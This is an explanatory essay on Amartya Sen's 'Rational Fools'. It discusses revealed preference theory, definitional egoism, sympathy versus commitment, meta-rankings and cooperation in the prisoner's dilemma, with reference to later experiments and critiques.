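# Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools" and the critique of the self-interested maximizer

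## What picture of human beings was Sen attacking?

*Rational Fools* (1977) is an essay by Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 1998. Sen gave it as the Herbert Spencer Lecture at Oxford in October 1976 and published it the following summer in the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, with the subtitle "A Critique of the Behavioral Foundations of Economic Theory". The essay criticizes the assumption, made in most economic models, that people rank all their options from best to worst, always choose the best, and care only about their own advantage. Sen objects that economists use the same ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what ought to happen, and actual choices.

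### Orderings, utility and choice

A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of all the available options. Completeness means that a person can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. A utility function assigns numbers to the options so that a higher-ranked option gets a higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so assigning three options 3, 2, 1 or 300, 20, 1 represents the same ranking.

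In the revealed preference approach, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, economists infer a person's preferences from their choices. Someone who chooses x when y was available is taken to prefer x. According to Silva-Leander's *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (2011), Samuelson worried that economists still relied on things nobody could observe, and he wanted a theory of the consumer based on observable choices.

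The approach does rule out some patterns of choice. Suppose somebody picks x from the menu {x, y} and, on another day, picks y from the menu {x, y, z}. Someone indifferent between x and y could consistently do both, so the example assumes that a sole choice shows a strict preference. The first choice then reveals a preference for x over y, and the second reveals a preference for y over x, since x was still available. A utility function that fitted both choices would need u(x) > u(y) and u(y) > u(x), which is impossible. Economists call the violated rule the weak axiom of revealed preference.

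Longer chains can fail in the same way, with x chosen over y, y over z, and z over x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that makes the link exact for data on what consumers buy. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, the data fit a consumer who maximizes a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if the data contain no cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference.

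A consistency test can refute the claim that a person's choices follow a single fixed ordering, but it doesn't test whether the person is selfish. Someone who ranked options by how much good they do for strangers could pass. The assumption that people are selfish must therefore come from somewhere else.

### A question with an egoist built into it

Sen begins with Francis Edgeworth, whose *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) stated as "the first principle of Economics" that every agent acts only from self-interest. Edgeworth did not believe this about real people. He thought the man of his own century was "for the most part an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", someone who was selfish but also cared somewhat about the general happiness. Sen asks why Edgeworth put so much work into the consequences of a premise he thought was false.

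In Sen's account, Edgeworth used the premise of self-interest partly because he applied it only to war and contract, where he thought moral feeling weighed little against self-interest. He also treated utilitarianism, with everyone acting for the happiness of all, as the only rival description, and people plainly do not trade like that. But people who do not act for the happiness of all need not be egoists. Sen points out that the claims of families, friends, local communities and social classes lie between the claims of oneself and the claims of everybody, and it would be hard to deny that they matter when people negotiate contracts.

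For more than a century before Edgeworth, writers had argued over how far selfish behaviour could bring about the general good. Herbert Spencer had given a reassuring but rather vague answer two years earlier. Edgeworth gave an exact one by modelling trade between self-seeking people and asking which outcomes lie in what economists now call the core. An outcome is in the core if nobody could gain without somebody else losing (Pareto optimality), nobody is worse off than without trade, and no group could do better by trading only among its members. Edgeworth showed that, under certain general assumptions, every equilibrium of a competitive market is in the core. He also showed that as the number of traders of each type grows without limit, the core shrinks towards the set of competitive equilibria.

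The two results are elegant, but the success they describe is fairly modest. An outcome can be in the core even if someone who came to market with almost nothing leaves with almost nothing. Sen remarks that such a person may be forgiven for not thinking this a "big deal".

Ninety years later, economists were still assuming self-interest because of the question they were asking. In their 1971 textbook *General Competitive Analysis*, Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn described a long line of economists since Adam Smith who held that self-interest, guided by prices, could produce an orderly and in some sense superior use of resources. Common sense would predict chaos, so Arrow and Hahn thought it important to learn "not only whether it is true, but whether it could be true". Answering that question requires a model of self-interested people, so, as Sen puts it, whether the model is realistic about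 human motives is not part of the inquiry.

Sen does not dispute Edgeworth's theorems about what egoists would do, since their validity does not depend on whether people are egoists. The problem arises when economists apply the model to actual wages or taxes, because a proof about what egoists could achieve is not evidence that real people are egoists.

### Egoism by definition

What Sen calls definitional egoism is a quicker route to the same figure, through small steps that each look harmless. Suppose Anna can keep £100 or give it to a strike fund, and she gives it. Under revealed preference, her choice shows that she prefers giving to keeping. If we assign numbers to match, say 2 for giving and 1 for keeping, and call them her utilities, then Anna has maximized her utility. If we then read "utility" as her welfare or her interest, which is close to its everyday meaning, we conclude that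 she served her own interest by giving away £100.

It makes no difference whether she wanted her colleagues to admire her, felt wretched about the strikers' children, or thought the cause just and hated parting with the money. As long as she is consistent, Sen writes, she may be "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant" and will still appear to maximize her own utility "in this enchanted world of definitions". Borrowing the distinction between tax avoidance and tax evasion, he says that Arrow and Hahn's justification avoids the issue of egoism, while the revealed preference approach is more like "a robust piece of evasion". Joseph Butler was already preaching against this kind of evasion in the Rolls Chapel in London in the 1720s.

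The resulting theory is not quite empty. Samuelson had insisted that it was not meaningless in the technical sense, and Sen agrees, because inconsistent choices would refute it. But in 1977 he doubted that anyone could test it cleanly on everyday behaviour. People like variety, so choosing fish on Monday and beef on Tuesday is not inconsistent. And when time passes between two choices, an observer cannot easily tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and some who thought it "patently false".

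That doubt is now dated. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, reports a powerful test of consistency that also gives a natural way to characterize changing tastes. But even a sharper test of consistency can't show whether someone is an egoist, because a consistent altruist passes it and an inconsistent egoist fails it.

Even a clear failure of consistency can be hard to interpret. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, retells a story from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner who chooses chicken over steak tartare, but switches to the steak tartare when the menu also includes frog legs. This is the forbidden pattern from the {x, y} and {x, y, z} example, yet it is sensible, because a kitchen that serves frog legs is probably good enough to trust with raw beef. Manners can have the same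 effect. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, describes Sen's example of a guest who will not take the last apple on the table but will take one when there are several.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, drew the general conclusion from this difficulty that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. In the 1977 essay, consistency was the only real content left in definitional egoism. Sen now went further and argued that even this content depends on knowing something about the person beyond the choices themselves.

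### Too little and too much

According to Sen, economists define preference by choice because they think the only way to find out someone's attitude to the alternatives is to watch what that person chooses. He adds that economists are not alone in this. In an English literature exam he once sat at Calcutta University, candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and then answer the question "Whom would you choose?"

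Sen replies that the approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little about the available evidence because, if "preference" and "welfare" keep their usual meanings, choice is only one source of information about them. One can also ask people, or notice that they are ill, hungry or miserable. It presumes too much about what a choice reveals, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be just one of them. An observer can infer from Anna's £100 that something mattered more to her than keeping the money, but not whether she is better off.

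The 1977 essay draws on Sen's earlier argument in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), which criticized Samuelson's hope for a theory of the consumer free of the old concept of utility. In a passage that Silva-Leander quotes, Sen argued that the real point of revealed preference lies in an "assumption of revelation", that choices disclose an underlying preference that exists before the choice and that the economist wants to know about. Without this assumption, the theory only catalogues behaviour, and anyone who keeps it has to defend it as a claim about people.

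Silva-Leander formalizes the objection in a small model. Each person has one ordering for self-centred motives, including sympathy with others, and another for moral or reasoned motives, and both can influence the choice. When the person picks x over y, the observer learns that at least one ordering favours x, but not which one, because several combinations of the two would have led to the same choice. Samuelson can infer welfare from choice only because he allows people a single motive.

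### "Utility" as a mere summary of choices

Many economists would answer that they do not hold the view Sen is attacking. For them, calling someone a "utility maximizer" is shorthand for saying that the person's choices are consistent, whether that person is kind, greedy or devout.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, give the most forthright version of this reply. They were writing against neuroeconomists, who wanted to use brain data to judge economic models, but their argument also applies to Sen's "non-choice sources of information". They argue that economists study choices because economic data come in that form, and that a medical examination cannot measure someone's risk aversion. If a psychological finding inspires a new theory, choices can test that theory as long as it predicts different ones; otherwise the change is "vacuous". (The blog post *"The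 Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes the passage at length.) By that standard, whether Anna gives from pity or from principle matters to economics only if it would change her behavior in some situation.

As a policy for predicting behaviour, this is hard to fault outright. It also greatly weakens Sen's charge that the approach presumes "too much", since an economist who never said that choices reveal welfare has not presumed it. Hédoin, who examined this defence in 2016, agrees that present-day revealed preference theory escapes part of Sen's critique because it does not deny that people have motives.

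Revealed preference theory still requires someone to decide what the options are, such as whether "steak tartare" is the same option in a good restaurant as in a doubtful one. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists must make some limited assumptions about the mind to settle this, but argues that preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) holds that economic models cannot avoid mental preferences.

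The harder test comes when economists stop predicting and start evaluating. The first welfare theorem holds that under certain conditions a competitive market reaches a Pareto optimum, where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. If "better off" only means "has something he would choose over what he had", the theorem shows only that no feasible rearrangement would move some people to things they would choose without moving others to things they would reject. That may be useful to know, but it does not show that markets are good for anybody. As Silva-Leander puts it, if choices revealed nothing about preference, and preference nothing about utility, we could learn nothing from market equilibria about Pareto optimality in the sense people care about.

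Economists need some assumption to link choice to welfare, and the economist Bernheim is unusually open about his. He lists three premises of standard welfare economics: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being; stable and coherent preferences govern our judgments; and those preferences guide our choices, because "when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves". Given these premises, an economist who wants to know whether a woman is better off with a salad than with a sandwich need only ask which she would choose. Bernheim himself rejects stable preferences as untenable and qualifies the other two premises, but he is comfortable keeping the principle that people choose in order to benefit themselves. This principle brings back the egoism that the thin definition of utility had excluded. Stating egoism as an assumption is more honest than building it into the meaning of a word, and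 the assumption, as a claim about people, could be false.

More data will not remove the need for some such assumption. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, show that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited observations of perfectly rational people. Let h(x|X) be how happy a person is when she takes x from the menu X. If she is rational, her choice from X shows which option on that menu makes her happiest. But policies change the menu, and no choice within one menu shows how happy she would have been with a different menu. Economists usually assume that h(x|X) = h(x|Y), meaning that an option brings the same happiness whatever else was on offer, but choices cannot show whether this is true.

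Kőszegi and Rabin's extreme case is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death, yet would be happiest if death were the only option. They are happy to rely on common sense to rule out such a person, but that judgment doesn't come from choice data. A more ordinary case is a woman who hates ending up with less money than someone else but hates hurting other people even more. She never harms anyone to get ahead, so an economist who looked only at her choices would not learn that she minds being behind.

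Kőszegi and Rabin do not think that this undermines welfare economics, because the extra assumptions are often mild and the usual methods work well enough for many purposes. That seems right for choices between salads and sandwiches, but the usual methods are least reliable when a choice involves other people. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) used both choice data and self-reported well-being to study classic experiments on social preferences. They found that the standard methods mismeasure welfare when choosing itself causes feelings such as guilt or pride.

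Gul and Pesendorfer also reply that welfare economics takes people's preferences as given and judges how well institutions perform, and that recommending anything on other grounds is "a form of social activism". This can be read as a case for respecting people's choices whether or not those choices make them happier, and many liberals would agree. But then the economist can praise the market only for letting people act on their choices, and has to give up saying that it makes them better off. An institution that lets Anna give £100 to the strike fund respects her choice. To count the gift as a gain in her own welfare, an economist would have to know that she was not making herself worse off out of what Sen calls commitment.

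## How does commitment differ from sympathy?

Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment by whether other people's suffering lowers your own welfare, and he uses torture as an example. If knowing that others are tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If knowing this does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Many people who campaign against torture presumably have both.

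### Sympathy

Sympathy, in Sen's sense, means that a person's welfare depends on the welfare of others. The influence can be negative, as when a man's success makes his rival miserable. Sen admits that "antipathy" would be a better name for the negative case, but he uses "sympathy" for both.

Sympathy need not lead to action. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, distinguishes contemplative sympathy, which is only a feeling, from active sympathy, where someone helps another person and feels better as a result. For example, a woman's sympathy is contemplative when she is happier after hearing that surgeons have saved her brother's life but played no part in saving him.

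Sen calls behaviour based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic". If the thought of the strikers' hungry children makes Anna wretched, and she gives her £100 to the strike fund to stop feeling that way, she is spending the money on her own relief. Peacock sets out three conditions for an action based on sympathy: it makes somebody else better off, it makes the helper better off, and the helper would not have done it without the prospect of her own gain.

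The charge that sympathy is egoistic applies only to people who help in order to feel better, and most kind people may not be like that. A father may be overjoyed when his daughter recovers without having nursed her for the sake of that joy. Philip Pettit, whom Peacock quotes, says that we favour people like the daughter because their welfare matters to us "in the same manner as our own", which does not sound like egoism. Sen noted in 1977 that a sympathetic person might have helped even if helping had brought her no comfort. Twenty years later he distinguished "altruism through sympathy", which he equated with self-interested benevolence, from cases where the other person's well-being "remains a separate concern".

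### Commitment, narrow and wide

Sen first defines a person as acting from commitment when she chooses an act that she believes will leave her with less personal welfare than another act open to her. This excludes mistakes, such as losing money on an investment she expected to be profitable. When the results are uncertain, she compares the expected welfare of each act, which is the average welfare of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

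Suppose keeping the £100 would give Anna a welfare of 10, and giving it away would give her 6, including any pleasure she takes in the gift. If she knows this and gives the money anyway, she acts from commitment in the narrow sense.

Suppose that keeping the money would also fill her with remorse and so reduce her welfare from 10 to 3. Giving, at 6, is now the best option for her, so it no longer counts as commitment under the narrow definition. Yet she may be giving because she thinks she ought to, not because of the remorse. Sen offers a wider definition, under which an act that is best for the agent still counts as commitment if she would have chosen it in at least one situation where it was not best for her. Anna qualifies if she would still give when her remorse was milder and keeping the money left her at 8, even if she would not give at a greater loss of welfare.

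Sen concedes that the wider sense of commitment is hard to apply, even to oneself, because people often do not know what they would do if things were different.

Sen illustrates commitment with Richard Dudgeon in Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*. British soldiers mistake Richard for a minister named Anderson, and he lets them take him away to hang. Judith, the minister's wife, supposes that he did it out of sympathy for her husband or love for her. Richard flatly denies this, saying that he cared much less for either of them than for himself, but that when it came to the point he could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's in. Sen says commitment is closely connected with morals, in a very broad sense that includes religious and political convictions, even badly argued ones.

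Peacock points out that the narrow definition allows the same act to count as both sympathy and commitment. A man might spend Saturday visiting a lonely neighbour because it cheers him up, though he knows that a football match would have cheered him up more. He acts for his own welfare, which makes the visit an action based on sympathy, but he also chooses less welfare than he could have had, which makes it commitment. Sen clearly meant the two categories to be distinct. The case is a bit strained, since a man who only wanted cheering up would normally go to the match, but the definition should still handle it.

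Peacock solves the problem by defining commitment entirely by the person's reason for acting. A committed choice may raise her welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged, provided that she has a moral reason that would have moved her whatever effect she expected on her welfare. This account fits both Sen's wider definition and the case of Richard Dudgeon. It also means that nobody can identify a committed act by adding up the agent's gains and losses.

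### The two apples

Sen illustrates the contrast with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B immediately takes the large apple. A protests that this is grossly unfair. B asks which one A would have taken, and A says the small one. B replies that A has no reason to complain, since the small apple is the one he got.

B seems to have won the argument, but some arithmetic shows why A's anger is odd. Suppose the large apple is worth 4 to whoever eats it and the small one 2, and A's welfare is the value of his own apple plus s times the value of B's, where s measures the strength of his sympathy. If A takes the small apple, his welfare is 2 + 4s. If he takes the large one, it is 4 + 2s. Taking the small apple is better for him only if 2 + 4s > 4 + 2s, or s > 1, which means he would have to care more about B's apple than about his own.

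Suppose s = 1.5. The small apple then gives A a welfare of 8 and the large one 7. When B grabs the large apple, A ends up with 8, the best result he could have had, so he should be delighted. If instead s = 0.5, the small apple gives him 4 and the large one 5. If he would still have taken the small apple, he would have been acting out of commitment, because that choice lowers his own welfare. Sen concludes from A's anger that sympathy was probably not A's reason.

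Brennan (2007), in *The Grammar of Rationality*, doubts with good reason that the story shows this. A may be angry because B broke the familiar norm that whoever chooses first should leave the better piece. On either reading, A gets the apple he says he would have taken, so losing the large one cannot by itself explain his anger. If he is angry about the broken norm, he could be angry even with s = 1.5, because people can resent bad manners that happen to suit them. His anger also doesn't prove that he would have followed the norm himself, since he might have said "the small one, of course" only because it was the right thing to say.

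Peacock (2011) takes up Brennan's discussion and uses the apples to describe one type of commitment, following social norms. On his account, Sen's picture of human beings is distinctive because it allows that they can bind themselves to a norm even when doing so leaves them worse off. If that is right, an appeal to norms is compatible with Sen's explanation, as long as A would have followed the norm to his own disadvantage. The story doesn't establish whether he would have, and Peacock writes in his later book on Sen that the example "leaves much unclear".

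Commitment should not be defined by norms alone, though. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality*, an essay on philanthropy, describes commitment as conforming to a social rule that the person regards as inviolable. That definition fits the apples example, but Richard Dudgeon was not following any social rule when he went to the gallows for a man he hardly cared about.

### What each one does to an economic model

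Sympathy fits fairly easily into standard economics. It is a kind of externality, in which one person's situation directly affects another's welfare. An economist can add a term to A's utility function, such as B's welfare multiplied by a weight s, and still assume that A chooses whatever is best for A.

Adding sympathy to the standard models does upset some familiar results. Suppose two rich neighbours each get satisfaction worth 60p from every £1 that a poor family receives, whoever gives it. Neither gives anything, because giving £1 would bring the giver only 60p worth of satisfaction. But if both gave £1, the family would receive £2 and each neighbour would get £1.20 worth of satisfaction for £1. Everyone would be better off, so the market outcome when each neighbour decides alone is not Pareto optimal. Sen says that sympathy defeats some of the standard theorems but by no means all of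 them, and that the basic structure of the models can stay as it is.

Commitment differs from sympathy because, in Sen's words, it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). Traditional models assume that the option a person chooses is at least as good for them as any other available option, and commitment breaks that assumption. Sen calls committed choices counterpreferential, meaning that the person chooses an option with lower expected welfare for them than another available option. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can choose against their preferences in a fuller sense of "preference".

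Adding a term to the utility function will not fix this. An economist who added 5 points to "giving" for Anna's sense of duty could predict her gift correctly, but the total would no longer measure her welfare.

### Where Sen expected to find it

Sen agrees that economics has little to do with people marching to the gallows. He says commitment plays little part in most private shopping, apart from rather exotic acts such as boycotting South African avocados or refusing to take holidays in Spain. He was writing during apartheid and just after Franco's death. Even sympathy may matter less to shoppers than the wish to keep up with the neighbours.

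Sen thinks commitment matters much more for public goods, such as roads and street lighting, which many people can use at once. Suppose a £100 street lamp would be worth £15 to each of ten residents, and the council proposes to charge each of them according to the benefit they report. A resident who wants to pay less may report £5. If they all do this, the reported benefits total £50 and the council rejects a lamp that was worth £150 to them.

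In the 1970s economists devised payment schemes that made it profitable to tell the truth. Sen admired their ingenuity but questioned the premise that people always give whichever answer pays them best. He illustrates the premise with a man who asks a stranger the way to the railway station. The stranger points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The man agrees, intending to open the envelope and check it for valuables. Sen also cites the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen, who argued that no society could survive without some norms of conduct, and that these are needed precisely where economic incentives are missing.

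Sen then claims that people act partly from commitment whenever they give answers, even truthful ones, that do not maximize their gain. But a man who would blush and stammer if he lied may tell the truth for his own comfort. Money is only part of welfare, as Sen insists elsewhere in the essay, so giving up money does not prove commitment.

Sen is cautious about attributing voting to commitment. Suppose a voter values her candidate's victory at £5,000 and has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Her expected gain from voting is a twentieth of a penny, less than the bus fare to the polling station. Yet turnout in large elections can be high. Sen suggests that many people simply want to register their true preference, and says that if this wish reflects a sense of commitment, their behaviour conflicts with the traditional view. The condition matters because some people may vote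 just because they enjoy it.

Sen's strongest case for commitment is probably work. No employer can watch everybody all the time, and a system of rewards and punishments that covered every bit of effort would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. Firms therefore depend on employees who do their jobs properly when nobody is looking. Sen was convinced that such problems had a lot to do with Britain's economic difficulties in the 1970s, though he gave no figures. He also mentioned China's Cultural Revolution as an extreme attempt to replace material incentives with commitment. That example is less convincing now, because we can learn little about what people will do out of conviction from a campaign that relied so heavily on terror.

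In many of these cases, people are committed to a particular group and not to humanity at large. Workers in a wage dispute may stand by one another with no thought for anyone outside the union, and their employers may do the same. Firms in an industry with only a few sellers sometimes keep prices up at their customers' expense without any formal agreement, relying on mutual trust and a sense of obligation limited to the industry. Sen remarks that recognizing commitment does not make human beings "excessively noble".

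### Experiments on the motives for giving

How often people act from commitment remains an empirical question. Sen said that "the mere observation of actual choices" could not settle it and that researchers would also need introspection and discussion. A boy who takes the smaller of two apples may act from sympathy, a sense of decency or fear of looking greedy. Experimenters can partly distinguish such motives by changing the situation so that they lead to different choices.

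Daniel Batson and colleagues tried this in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Forty-four women students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving painful electric shocks, and then had the chance to take her place. If they declined, half would have to keep watching and half could leave. To increase empathy, the experimenters led half of each group to believe that Elaine was much like them. Among the women who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64 percent volunteered if they would have to keep watching, but only 18 percent if they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, the figures were 82 and 91 percent.

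The women with little empathy seem to have wanted mainly to stop watching. Batson concluded that the others wanted to help Elaine for her own sake. But each group had only eleven women, and a woman who left the room would still know what was happening to Elaine. In Sen's example, knowing about torture is enough to make you sick. The experiment cannot rule out that some women volunteered out of sympathy in the egoistic sense, because they expected to feel terrible about Elaine all evening.

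Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes studied social pressure in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006) using a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the recipient has to accept the division. After the dictators decided how to split $10, the experimenters offered them $9 to leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game. A dictator who cares only about how much money each person gets should refuse, because a dictator who stays can keep the whole $10, or keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of 40 dictators took the $9 in the first study, and 9 of 21 did so in the second. When the recipient would never find out about the game in any case, only 1 of 24 took the $9.

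Most of those who left were therefore worried about what the recipient would expect or think. A pure sense of duty to share would have applied just as much when the recipient was uninformed. But leaving does not prove that someone has no principles. In the formal model of social values in *A Theory of Decency* (Ellingsen and Mohlin, 2019), decent people tend to avoid situations that encourage them to be generous. For example, a man who would certainly give to a beggar if he met one may cross the street to avoid the meeting.

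The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier ran a door-to-door collection for *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012) and left flyers at some houses announcing when the collector would call. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When it included a box to tick to avoid the visit, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent, mostly because of fewer gifts under $10. They estimated that refusing a collector for a local charity felt as bad as losing $3.80, and that on average their campaign left the people it approached worse off.

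When a charity collector comes to the door, a donor may give $3 to avoid embarrassment that she would pay $3.80 to escape. Given that the collector is already there, she has done what is best for herself. Her gift does not show commitment, and it shows sympathy only if the cause moves her. The charity's accounts would not distinguish it from a gift made out of conviction.

None of these experiments separates duty from the wish to avoid guilt. Someone who believes she ought to give usually also expects to feel guilty if she doesn't, so changing the audience or offering a way out tends to affect both motives. To apply Sen's wider definition, researchers would need to know whether she would still give if she felt no guilt about refusing, and she may not be able to tell them.

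## Can one preference ordering describe a person, and can it explain cooperation?

In the traditional model, a single ordering represents Anna's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asks in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). It can't when Anna gives £100 to the strike fund out of conviction. She would be better off keeping the money, so an ordering based on her welfare would rank keeping it above the choice she actually made.

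### The social moron

A person fully described by a single preference ordering could still be "rational" in the limited sense that his choices are consistent. But Sen writes that he must be "a bit of a fool" if he has no use for the distinctions between his interests, his duties and his choices, and that purely economic man is close to being a "social moron". Such a man could not make sense of a friend who said that she would have been happier at home but had promised to come to his party. He would take her coming as proof that the party made her happier.

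Sen argues that traditional economic theory has too little structure to describe people. Most people can distinguish what would be good for them from what they ought to do and what they will probably do, but the theory has no way to represent these differences. Other critics sometimes make the opposite complaint, that the theory has too much structure because real people are simpler than its models.

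The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed two orderings for each person in 1955. A person's "ethical" preferences are what she prefers on impersonal social grounds alone, that is, what she would choose if she had an equal chance of ending up in anybody's position. Her "subjective" preferences are what she actually prefers, whether because of her own interests or for any other reason.

Sen thinks Harsanyi's distinction between ethical and subjective preferences helps a little, but he can't see where commitment belongs in it. Suppose that Anna could also send her £100 to famine relief, and that this would do the most good. Her ethical preferences would then rank famine relief first, while her subjective preferences, if they follow her welfare, would rank keeping the money first. She gives it to the strike fund because the strikers are her workmates, and neither ordering ranks that option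 first. Harsanyi could stretch "subjective" to cover whatever she chooses, but then her subjective preferences would no longer describe her welfare.

Two orderings are also too few for moral judgment. One ranking of the options may be more ethical than a second and less ethical than a third, and a person who wants to live better may need to know about all three.

### Ranking the rankings

Sen's remedy, which he first proposed at a conference in Bristol in 1972, is what he calls a meta-ranking. An ordinary preference ordering ranks the actions open to a person, and a meta-ranking ranks all the possible orderings of those actions, for example from more to less moral.

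Suppose the strike fund also accepts £20, so that X contains three actions: giving nothing, giving £20 and giving £100. Leaving out ties, there are six ways to order them. Sen's own illustration uses four orderings, which might look like this for Anna:

| Ordering | What it represents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | The most moral ordering | £100 | £20 | Nothing |
| C | Anna's actual choices | £20 | £100 | Nothing |
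| A | Her welfare, including sympathy | £20 | Nothing | £100 |
| B | Her welfare without sympathy | Nothing | £20 | £100 |

Anna sympathizes with the strikers' children enough that giving £20 makes her better off than giving nothing, but giving £100 would make her worse off than if she gave nothing. Without any sympathy, she would be best off giving nothing. When all three options are open, she gives £20, as would someone with the same sympathy who sought only her own welfare. If the fund refuses small gifts, she shows commitment by giving £100, even though giving nothing would leave her better off.

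One morality that Sen considers ranks these orderings M, C, A, B, from best to worst. It places A above B because it values self-interest that includes the pleasures and pains of sympathy over self-interest that doesn't. It places C above A because C reflects Anna's actual choices, which go some way beyond self-interest. Saying only that M is the most moral ordering would leave out these comparisons. Most people compromise between morality and their other aims, so a moral view that can compare the compromises is of some use to them.

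M may be the same as one of the other three rankings, since a morality that approved of self-interest might put A at the top. A meta-ranking can also be incomplete. Someone may be sure that M is better than the rest but not know how to compare A with C. Sen expects many moral meta-rankings to be partial in this way.

Meta-rankings can express political priorities or class interests as well as moral views. They can also express a wish to have different tastes, such as liking vegetarian food more or enjoying smoking less. A heroin user may be better off with the drug, given his present cravings, and still prefer not to have them.

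An economist who only watches Anna's choices can discover at most ordering C, and only if her choices fit an ordering. Silva-Leander has looked for versions of the revealed preference axiom that would connect choices with underlying preferences more loosely. Sen himself suggests talking to people, and he describes a technique that came out of discussions with the game theorist Ken Binmore.

Suppose Anna's welfare is 11 if she gives £20, 10 if she gives nothing and 6 if she gives £100. Ordering A records the order but not the size of the gaps. To learn about the gaps, the economist shows her other orderings and asks which is closest to A, much as the police ask a witness to compare photofit pictures. Ordering B swaps her two best options, which differ by 1. Ordering C swaps her two worst, which differ by 4. If she says B is closer to A, he learns that the gap between giving nothing and giving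 £100 is larger than the gap between giving £20 and giving nothing. Sen says the economist can work out her welfare function as precisely as he likes by continuing to rankings of ever higher order.

The method relies on Anna knowing her own preferences and reporting them truthfully, which revealed preference theorists hoped to avoid. A meta-ranking also can't predict her behavior by itself, because Anna may rank M above C and still go on acting on C. Sen grants that he is offering a structure with which people could build quite different theories.

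### The prisoner's dilemma

Sen thinks the structure can help explain why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a player gets 4 for defecting while the other cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 1 for cooperating while the other defects. Defecting then brings 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 2 each when they could have had 3. Sen adds that the conflict can persist even when the players repeat the game many times.

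The bad result did not surprise Sen, who found the same conflict behind Rousseau's distinction between the general will and the will of all. Standard theory had trouble explaining why real people often avoid that result. Even in laboratory experiments, players frequently cooperated. Sen quotes Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's remark that ordinary players are evidently not sophisticated enough to see that defecting is the only defensible strategy, and that this failing saves them from losing. He suggests that the players may instead be more sophisticated than the theory. A player may ask what preferences she would like the other player to have and then, on roughly Kantian grounds, consider having those preferences herself or acting as if she did.

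Sen (1974) had already worked this out in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, using two alternative orderings. Macintosh (1991) presents them alongside the true payoffs in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the table, higher numbers mark outcomes the player ranks higher.

| What happens | True payoff | Assurance ordering | Other-regarding ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| She defects, he cooperates | 4 | 3 | 2 |
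| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| She cooperates, he defects | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A player who acts on the other-regarding ordering cooperates whatever the other does. A player who acts on the assurance ordering cooperates only if she expects the other to cooperate. If both players act as if they had one of these orderings, and any player using the assurance ordering expects the other to cooperate, both cooperate. Each then gets a true payoff of 3, which serves their own interests better than the 2 they would get if both acted on those interests and defected.

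A player with the assurance ordering cooperates only if she is confident enough that the other player will too. Suppose the numbers in the assurance column measure how strongly she cares about each outcome, and she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability π. Cooperating is then worth 4π + 1(1 − π) = 1 + 3π to her, and defecting is worth 3π + 2(1 − π) = 2 + π, so she cooperates only if π is greater than one half. Different numbers would change this threshold, but it would always be above zero.

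With many players, the need for trust can become much greater. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, returns to a 1967 paper in which Sen discussed how much a society should save for the future. In Sen's "isolation paradox", defecting is best for each person whatever the others do. In his "assurance problem", cooperating is best if and only if everybody else cooperates. Universal cooperation is stable in the assurance problem because nobody gains by leaving it, but so is universal defection. People who all want to cooperate can end up defecting because each doubts that the others will cooperate.

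Macintosh asks why a player with the true payoffs would ever start to behave differently. If she alone adopts the other-regarding ordering, she gets 1 against a defector. The assurance ordering protects her against someone she knows will defect, but when the players choose in secret, it gives neither a reason to go ahead. He argues that she can't keep her old ordering alongside the new one either, because she would then prefer exploiting the other player to mutual cooperation and also prefer the reverse, which would make her "conflicted, not moral".

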